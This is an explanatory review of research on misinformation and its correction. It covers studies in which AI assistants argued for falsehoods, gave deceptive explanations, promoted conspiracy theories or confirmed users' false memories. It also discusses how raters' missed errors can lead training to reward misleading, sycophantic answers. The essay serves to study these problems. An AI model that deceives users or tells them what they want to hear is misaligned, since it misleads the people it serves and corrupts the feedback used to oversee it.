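People who remember that a claim was withdrawn may still use it to explain events. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the standard example, people read that flammable materials in a closet caused a warehouse fire and later learn that the closet was empty. Many remember the correction but still blame the materials when asked why the fire was so intense.

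Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether warnings make people rely less on misinformation after it has been corrected. In their first experiment, 125 students read about a minibus accident whose victims were described as elderly. Four of the five groups later read that the passengers were not elderly. Everyone then answered questions such as why rescuers had trouble getting people out of the bus, and the researchers counted references to old age.

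Students who read no retraction made an average of 5.1 such references. Those who read only the retraction made 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. A general warning that facts are sometimes published without being checked brought the average to 3.4, which was not reliably better than the retraction alone. A specific warning that explained the continued influence effect, with examples, reduced it to 2.1. Telling students that the passengers were actually a college hockey team returning from a victory party worked about as well (2.2).

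The general warning helped students who remembered the retraction. Unlike readers warned only that a story contains errors, they had a particular claim to suspect. Warned students wrote about as much and remembered other details about as well as those who read only the retraction, so the specific warning didn't work by making them say less.

The second experiment combined the specific warning with the news about the hockey team. References to old age fell to an average of 1.0, but 17 of 42 students still made at least one. Disbelief doesn't seem to explain this. Among the 17 students the researchers asked about the correction, those who doubted it made no more references than those who believed it, though the groups were very small.

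One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event and would rather keep a discredited detail than leave a gap in the model. The hockey team fills that gap, which fits Mullet and Marsh's point about replacement. But the specific warning worked equally well without filling a gap. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang think warned people examine what comes to mind more carefully before using it.

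### Whether a correction should repeat the error

Marsh and Stanley advise against restating a false claim when correcting it, because repetition makes the claim more fluent. The 2026 eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tested corrections with and without this repetition. Its 74 participants read short news reports about invented events, such as a bushfire supposedly lit on purpose. A second report left the cause uncorrected, gave a new cause (lightning), or repeated the original claim, said that authorities had ruled it out, and gave the new cause.

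| Measure | No retraction | New cause only | Reminder and new cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning from the original cause, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recalled the original cause | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| Recalled the new cause | n/a | 65% | 77% |
| Recalled that the account had changed | n/a | 32% | 53% |

The reminder made people recall the original cause more often but rely on it less. They also read the second report slightly faster when it contained the reminder (219 words per minute instead of 210), which the researchers take as a sign that the reminder helped readers connect the two accounts. Remembering an error therefore isn't necessarily harmful if people also remember that it was wrong.

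However, the reminder version both repeated the original claim and explicitly said it was false, while readers of the other version had to work out for themselves that lightning ruled out arson. The explicit denial could account for some or all of the small improvement in reasoning among readers of the reminder version.

Participants also answered the questions after every four events they read about, when they could still remember many of the corrections. The danger Marsh and Stanley describe would be greatest later, when a claim feels familiar but the correction has faded from memory. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* similarly suggests that repeating a falsehood may help or hurt, depending on whether people recollect enough about it to counter its familiarity.

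### Invented events and known facts

These retraction experiments provide little direct evidence about knowledge neglect, because readers had no prior knowledge of the minibus or the bushfire to neglect. Their only grounds for rejecting the original claim came from the correction.

*You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) came closer to testing ordinary knowledge. One of its three experiments used invented events, but the other two used false claims that people commonly encounter in the real world. Across 2,279 participants, corrections told as stories worked no better than factual ones, whether the test came immediately or two days later. But many people believe common myths, so a correction often has to teach the truth for the first time. A reader who already knows the right answer about Edison may only need a correction to make her notice that the story contradicts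 it.

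## Conversations with AI assistants that state falsehoods

A reader can pass over a story's claim that Franklin invented the light bulb without noticing that it conflicts with what she knows. If she tells an AI assistant that Edison invented it and the assistant answers that Franklin did, she can hardly miss the conflict. She then has to decide whether to keep her answer while the assistant argues against it.

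Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put people in this position in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The researchers treated 0% as a pure guess, so 50% means halfway between a guess and certainty.

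Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false statements. The researchers warned participants that it might not always be correct. Across the first four conversations, a participant's advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

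In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about (21% and 23% confidence on average). The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In the third experiment, the last question was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant had to argue for a falsehood. About half of these students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults got advice from GPT-5 or another participant. They had been sure of their answer to the last question (90%), rightly or wrongly.

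The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer on the last question, depending on how often it had been right before.

| Participant's first answer, and type of advice | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsure; conversation with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure; conversation without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct; conversation with feedback | 67% | n/a | 21% |
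| Sure and correct; conversation without feedback | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| Sure and correct; hint with feedback | 25% | n/a | 6% |
| Sure and correct; hint without feedback | 19% | n/a | 16% |
| Sure; conversation with GPT-5, with feedback | 90% | 55% | n/a |
| Sure; conversation with a person, with feedback | 51% | 45% | n/a |

The researchers estimated that about 40% of the unsure participants in the first experiment would have switched anyway, but only about 3% of the students in the third, who were sure and correct. Conversations still overturned 42% of those students' answers, and hints overturned 17%.

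Without feedback, participants followed an assistant that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right. The design made the two hard to tell apart, so this may not reflect a failure to use what they knew. Participants felt sure of their answers to all of the first four questions, but two were wrong. Every assistant agreed with them on two questions. The always-wrong assistant contradicted their two right answers, while the always-right one contradicted their two wrong ones.

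### Being sure and being right

Jones and colleagues compared true and false arguments by pooling 677 cases in which a language model disagreed with a participant and the model's track record could not explain the result. They estimated that, at 50% confidence, people gave up a right answer 82% of the time and a wrong one 83%. At 90% confidence, those rates fell to 60% and 77%. False arguments were therefore about as persuasive as true ones when people were unsure, but less persuasive when people were confident.

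The drop from 82% to 60% is partly because confident people change their minds less often anyway. The study's formula for chance switching gives a rate of 25% at 50% confidence and 5% at 90% confidence. Among people who would otherwise have kept a right answer, the assistant persuaded about 76% at the lower confidence level and 58% at the higher. By this rough calculation, higher confidence reduced the influence of false arguments by about a quarter.

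The pooled analysis was exploratory. In the planned tests, truth had no advantage in the first experiment, where people were unsure. In the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, but the difference for GPT-5 (78% and 63%) could have been due to chance. The models abandoned 8% of the false positions they had to defend, but almost none of the true ones. Leaving out those conversations slightly weakened the overall advantage of truth but not its link with confidence.

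Confidence is also a poor measure of knowledge here, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If people who didn't know the answer had chosen each option equally often, another 45% would have been right by luck, leaving 10% based on knowledge. The true figure is probably higher, since on some questions most people chose the wrong option. But many of the "confidently correct" participants may have had a lucky intuition, and those who knew the answer may have been better protected than the average suggests.

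The researchers also asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher got more answers right but were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

### Why a conversation differs from a story

In the story experiments, planted errors misled readers as much about facts they knew as about facts they didn't. A reduction of about a quarter differs from that result, but only modestly, and the story experiments may have been too small to detect a reduction that size.

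The tasks also differ in ways that should make knowledge more useful in a conversation. Participants had just answered the question, both options were on the screen, and the assistant openly disagreed with them, so they didn't have to notice an error while following a plot. Metcalfe and Eich's students, who saw a false word in red immediately after answering a question, were also more likely to keep correct answers they had been confident about.

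In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. With only a hint, the figures were 25% and 32%. Adding a conversation therefore raised acceptance of true answers by 56 percentage points and of false ones by 16. Perhaps conversations gave knowledgeable students an argument to test, so they could ask questions and catch contradictions. But on the first question, students in conversations switched to true answers only slightly more often than to false ones (65% and 59%), so this explanation is tentative.

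A planted error is more like a hint, because it comes without reasons. Knowledge may help people mainly when they have an argument to examine, which would fit both sets of results. But conversations overturned more right answers than hints did, so having an argument to examine didn't make people safer overall.

A participant who gives up a right answer after discussing it may have been persuaded by a false argument rather than have neglected what she knew. The questions also tested reasoning more than stored facts. Students who abandoned an answer they were 95% sure of because of one unexplained line from the assistant seem more like readers who adopt planted errors, though they may have thought the assistant was more likely to be right.

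The timing also differed. Jones and colleagues measured answers immediately and never retested anyone, so their results can't show whether the changes lasted. An experiment closer to the story experiments would test people's knowledge first, have an assistant mention a false fact while answering a different question, and ask about that fact two weeks later.

### Explanations, detail and tone

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* that explanations made false verdicts more convincing. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then could revise each rating after seeing a verdict from the language model GPT-3. Half the verdicts were wrong, and some participants also saw an explanation.

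A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. A deceptive explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

Danry and colleagues measured prior knowledge only by asking people how much they knew about each topic. Those who claimed more knowledge were no better at resisting wrong verdicts, and believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. But people can overrate what they know, and someone who knows about a topic may still not know whether a particular headline is true.

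Trivia would be a better test of stored facts, but the researchers seem to have scored at least one item backwards. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classify an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. They measured beliefs only immediately before and after the verdicts.

The wording of an answer also matters. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each, and rated them again. Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each and added statistics. The tone was hedged ("might"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

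The researchers measured how far people moved toward the AI's position:

belief shift = a × (second rating − first rating)

Here, a is 1 if the response supports the claim and −1 if it opposes the claim. Someone who moves from 30 to 45 after a supportive response has shifted 15 points but still leans toward "false". If she moves to 60 instead, she has shifted 30 points and now leans toward "true".

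An assistant doesn't have to sound especially certain to be persuasive. Plain responses shifted beliefs by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic ones and 10.6 for hedged ones. More detail increased the shift by about 4 points. Plain wording also made people switch sides more often than hedged wording did, while emphatic wording had no reliable advantage over hedged wording.

People with stronger initial beliefs shifted less and switched sides less often. But the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct, so people whose strong beliefs kept them from switching on those questions stayed wrong. Wu and colleagues did not measure knowledge separately or retest anyone. Their results suggest how a false answer might gain influence, but not whether someone who knew better would reject it.

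### Arguments when people are unsure

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans took part. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory.

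In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither study found that arguing against the theories was reliably more persuasive than arguing for them, although the researchers' fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. This finding agrees with Jones's result for people who were unsure.

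In the third study, the model was instructed to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by just 4.6 points when told to promote a theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against one. The difference arose partly because the model often ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

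An argument can mislead without many false statements. In the first study, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory. The model could select true facts and leave out their context. Someone who checks such an argument sentence by sentence may find nothing that contradicts what she knows. If she is then misled, her mistake would not be knowledge neglect.

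After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants learned that the AI might have used false information, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People who had only heard arguments against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting level. The first conversation may have had some lasting influence, though the rebuttal may also have been less persuasive than a full argument against the theory.

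Costello and colleagues did not test what participants knew about their theories, or whether the corrected beliefs later returned. The second question matters because people can keep reasoning from claims they know have been withdrawn. A conversation that corrects one falsehood also may not help people reject others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

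People learning a new subject from a chatbot also have little knowledge with which to reject its errors. Learners who encountered errors got an average of 25% to 30% of practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. Some tried to check the chatbot against what they already knew, which is a weak method for beginners. The study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, was a quasi-experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Much of the rest probably reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to use it.

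In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, but did better when it was right. In the conspiracy studies, people who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, whether the model argued for or against the conspiracy.

### False memories after talking with a chatbot

False-memory experiments come closer to testing errors people could have rejected, because participants see the relevant information themselves. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

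Participants answered these questions in a survey, with a scripted chatbot, or with a language-model chatbot, while a control group skipped them. The language-model chatbot confirmed whatever people said and elaborated on it. When participants accepted the nonexistent car, the chatbot praised their attention to detail. The table shows how often participants had false memories of the five details immediately and a week later.

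| Interview after the video | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot using a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

False memories were as common among the chatbot users after a week as on the first day, but the gap between them and the control group shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The control group made more errors on the second test, perhaps partly because the first test had already asked about the same details.

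The scripted chatbot did not reliably mislead people more than the survey did, so the language model's larger effect probably came from its confirmations rather than from chatting alone. However, Chan and colleagues did not check what each person remembered before the interview, and someone who never noticed how the robbers arrived had no memory of it to neglect. Remembering a two-minute video is also different from knowing a fact for years.

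Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested memory for a text instead. Their 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then read an honest or misleading AI summary, discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. The misleading versions mixed false points with real ones. Afterward, participants said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

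The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, and people who talked with it also recognized the fewest real points. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

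The researchers tested memory only once, soon after the conversation or summary, and did not measure what participants already knew about the subjects. They also asked participants what the article had said, not what was true. A participant might wrongly remember reading a claim about Thai elections but doubt it, or correctly remember that it came from the chatbot and still believe it.

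## Raters who check long AI answers

AI companies hire people to judge their models' answers. These raters may score a single answer, choose the better of two, or mark errors in a text. Developers use the results to compare and train models. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This teaches the chatbot to produce what raters approve of, including errors they overlook.

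Suppose two answers about electric light are equally good, except that one has an extra paragraph that wrongly credits Franklin with inventing the light bulb. Suppose also that the longer answer is preferred for its detail by 20% of the raters who notice the error and 60% of those who miss it. If half the raters notice, the longer answer wins 40% of comparisons, and training discourages answers like it. If only a fifth notice, it wins 52%, and training encourages them.

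Research on knowledge neglect suggests that the raters themselves might also change. The full worry has four premises:

1. Raters miss errors in long answers.
2. They later take some of the missed errors for facts.
3. Those false beliefs affect their later ratings.
4. Models learn from the ratings.

Training can reward false answers even if raters never come to believe them. Raters who do believe them may also start marking correct answers as wrong.

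### Errors missed in medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how many errors people miss in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They collected 541 answers, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, averaging eight sections each. For 140 of the answers, they had told the chatbot to insert a factual error. In the first check, eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers rated each answer as a whole, then judged its sections one by one.

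Of the 1,741 sections analyzed, the annotators agreed on an error in only six and disagreed about another 402. The researchers then asked GPT-5 to look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no annotator had. With a few additions, this made 834 doubtful sections for other people to adjudicate. Twenty-one general practitioners judged the sections from their own knowledge, while 156 fact-checkers had to look for published sources. Both groups saw the comments from the first check and from GPT-5. The practitioners found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

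| Checker and standard of comparison | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| One annotator, judged by practitioners | 21% | 87% |
| One annotator, judged by fact-checkers | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5, judged by practitioners | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-5, judged by fact-checkers | 80% | 90% |

The comparison favors GPT-5 because the sections shown to the adjudicators were chosen partly on the basis of its flags. In new runs that did not affect that choice, GPT-5 typically found 67% of the errors by the practitioners' standard and 74% by the fact-checkers'. The adjudicators also counted some wrong references and missing information as errors, although the first annotators were not required to check references. Comments about references or missing information applied to at most 43% of the sections where practitioners found errors. Even if an annotator had missed all of those sections,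 she would have caught fewer than four in ten of the remaining sections with errors.

Cecil and Freedman did not test what the first annotators knew, and the annotators probably missed some errors because they didn't know the facts. But the practitioners identified an error from their own knowledge in 65% of their judgments, before taking the comments into account, and said they needed more research in only 12%. The medical professionals in the first check caught just 12% of what the practitioners counted as errors. The two groups were different people, and the practitioners knew that earlier reviewers had raised doubts about the passages. Still, the contrast suggests that doctors miss many errors in a full answer that they could recognize in a short excerpt that someone has already questioned.

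An answer's overall accuracy rating only weakly reflected its errors. The correlation between the rating and the share of faulty sections was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible average rating contained at least one faulty section.

Specialists also struggle with long reports in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students check claims in AI-written reports on research questions the students had chosen. The claims included 143 hidden test items, 120 of which the researchers had altered to contain an error. The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, making 56 mistakes. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 altered ones, or 28%.

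Some of the altered claims cited the wrong source or generalized too far, so even a student who knew the subject well could have no stored fact that contradicted them. Huang and colleagues also noticed in a pilot that annotators paid close attention to the first several claims but did worse as the work went on. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to check.

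### Length, references and unreliable marks

When raters don't check each claim, they may judge an answer by how thorough it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to be more satisfied with long, formally structured answers and to treat the number of references as a sign of credibility, even when the sources were irrelevant or didn't exist. One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. A chatbot said the charter didn't exist but then listed supposed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

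The three evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their judgments all belonged to the research team. The study also did not vary length or references while keeping the content the same, so it can suggest what influenced the evaluators but not how strongly.

Three studies of larger collections of votes found that longer answers did better, but their findings on citations differed. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations, and that citations irrelevant to the claim helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *SciArena* (2025), which used a platform for questions about scientific literature, found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges preferred fewer citations in total and penalized mismatches between the text and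 the reference list. Length helped less in *SciArena* than in *Search Arena*. Some longer answers may have done better because they were more useful.

Raters can also mark errors that aren't there. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to compare hotel summaries with the descriptions they came from. Two people marked the errors in each summary. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, their agreement on the location and type of errors was only 0.20 for longer descriptions and 0.11 for shorter ones. Counting any overlap in location as agreement raised these figures to 0.34 and 0.28.

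Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which included the claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Experts examined a sample of 60 marks and found no actual error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) similarly reports that only 45.3% of a sample of 108 human marks were judged correct.

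These studies show that human marks can be unreliable, but they provide less evidence about raters missing errors in long answers. The hotel summaries were short, and the workers mainly erred by marking too much. Rewarding short, vague answers that contain little to mark would be a different failure from rewarding confident falsehoods.

### What raters believe afterward

No published study appears to have tested whether raters come to believe the errors they miss in AI answers. The idea that they do is an inference from the experiments with distorted questions and stories.

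The closest test of people in similar work is *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024), which studied 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who review posts for technology companies. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, answered some questionnaires, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, so experience in judging content evidently did not stop repetition from influencing them.

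In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines' accuracy from the start. For them, repetition no longer made false headlines seem truer. This matters for AI raters because they often have to judge accuracy. But a rater who is asked which answer is more helpful, or which has the better tone, may be more like the moderators who rated how interesting the headlines were.

The experiments also provide limited evidence that earlier exposure can affect later ratings, since the moderators' second task was to judge accuracy. Lin and colleagues warn that repeated exposure could make moderators less accurate and lower the quality of the data used to train automatic filters. But they didn't test this in the moderators' actual work, and the later judgments came in the same session. They also didn't check whether the moderators already knew that the false headlines were false.

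A false belief affects AI ratings only if the same claim, or something that depends on it, comes up again. A rater who has adopted "Franklin" can still judge recipes or computer code without the belief affecting her ratings. But she may soon see the claim again if she compares several answers to the same question, especially if different models make the same mistake.

This indirect harm is probably smaller than the direct harm from missed errors. As a made-up example, suppose raters miss 600 of 1,000 errors and come to believe 60 of those. If one in ten of the 60 comes up again, the raters' false beliefs can distort six later ratings, compared with the 600 errors that have already gone uncriticized. A false belief could matter more if it concerned a common topic, or if a rater wrote it into guidelines that others follow.

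### How ratings reach the model

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that training from human feedback depends on people judging answers accurately. If they don't, training can reward answers that look good but mislead the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied one version of this problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None of the rating studies described here trained a model on the ratings it collected, so they cannot show how much missed errors change a model's behavior.

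Developers also use AI models as raters, so they rely less directly on people. But they may still use human labels to decide which AI rater to trust. When Cecil and Freedman compared GPT-5's flags with only the first-pass labels that all annotators agreed on, 2% of the flags counted as correct. After adjudication, 90% did. A developer who relied on the original labels might have rejected a useful checker because it found errors that people had missed.

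### Why raters may differ from story readers

Raters usually know to look for errors, can often consult sources, and don't have a plot to follow. In the reading experiments, judging accuracy helped people most when they knew the relevant fact, and readers rarely repeated errors they had marked. Raters may also forget most of what they read, since someone who judges hundreds of claims a day is unlikely to remember a passing remark about an inventor two weeks later.

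Just knowing that errors are likely may not help much. Ye and colleagues found that general warnings did not reliably change the effect of repetition on perceived truth, whether people saw them before reading the statements or before the later test. Indicating whether particular statements were true did change it. Telling a rater to look out for mistakes is closer to a general warning, unless she checks the specific claim she is reading.

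Raters could miss errors more often than readers did in the story experiments, because of how much text they check and how models write. The evaluators in Oliveira's study relied more on appearances as the material became denser. Language models learn to produce plausible text, so many of their errors are likely to resemble the truth, as "Moses" resembles "Noah". A rater may also absorb a false claim because she doesn't know the subject, but that is ignorance rather than knowledge neglect.

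Raters also do not usually have an AI assistant argue against something they have said. They may read a false claim without noticing any disagreement, so belief changes measured in conversations are a poor guide to what happens during rating.

### Checking claims and consulting sources

Having raters judge each claim separately makes it harder for them to pass over a statement because the whole answer seems good. But Cecil and Freedman's annotators had to judge every section and still missed most of the errors. A section could contain several claims, and a rater can mark it accurate without checking any of them. Judging claims separately probably helps most when raters must also give a reason or find evidence.

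Careful checking is slow. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to build a set of 944 checked claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds. Experts checked a sample of about 40 claims from each report, chosen for their importance and risk of error. For long answers, checking the most important claims thoroughly may be more useful than checking every claim hurriedly.

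In the medical study, AI researchers found 37% of the errors and students 22%, compared with 12% for medical professionals, by the practitioners' standard. Looking up sources may explain the difference, because the researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. However, the three groups checked different selections of answers, so the requirement may not be the reason. One source also can't cover every claim in a long answer.

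Jain and colleagues tested ways of giving raters evidence. Their 475 participants checked sentences from Gemini's answers and could search the web. An AI checker judged the same sentences. The researchers kept the checker's verdicts when its confidence was high and gave the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
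| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations shown to people | 91.3% |

Showing raters the AI checker's verdicts, explanations and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the evidence helped when the checker was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. The evidence gives raters the relevant fact when they need it, so they don't have to recall it. But the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more leading forms of help began to do harm. A stronger checker would also leave fewer sentences where raters could improve on its results.

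### Second checks and feedback

A second check can find many errors that the first missed. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues re-examined news summaries that people had already checked against the original articles. A language model flagged possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers found at least one error in 128 of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had labeled error-free.

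A model used as the only second checker would still miss errors. In the medical study, GPT-5 missed between 20% and 29% of the known errors, including some that people had caught. Adding more human raters and taking a majority vote would also work poorly, because often only one of them notices an error. It makes more sense to recheck anything that even one checker flags.

A model's arguments can mislead the person who makes the final decision. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, took two collections of summaries and re-examined cases where two models disagreed with the human label or with each other. When both models disagreed with the label, adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases from one collection and 87% from the other. But the adjudicators were two of the researchers, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding,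 so their agreement may partly reflect how persuasive those explanations were.

Huang and colleagues could measure this risk because they knew the right answers to their test claims. In the first round of review, the PhD students saw an AI checker's verdicts and reasons. They corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes that the checker caught and abandoned only 4 of the 23 correct verdicts that it disputed. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%, though part of the improvement may have come from revisiting the same claims several times.

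Hidden test claims like these can show how many errors raters miss during ordinary work. They may also keep raters alert, since people catch more distorted questions when errors are common. But each test exposes raters to another falsehood, so they need to learn the answers afterward, as Huang's students did. Raters also need to be told when a second check finds a real error they missed, because correcting the label protects the training data but doesn't correct what the rater may have absorbed. A rater is more likely to remember the correction if it comes soon after her verdict and shows both her mistake and the right answer.
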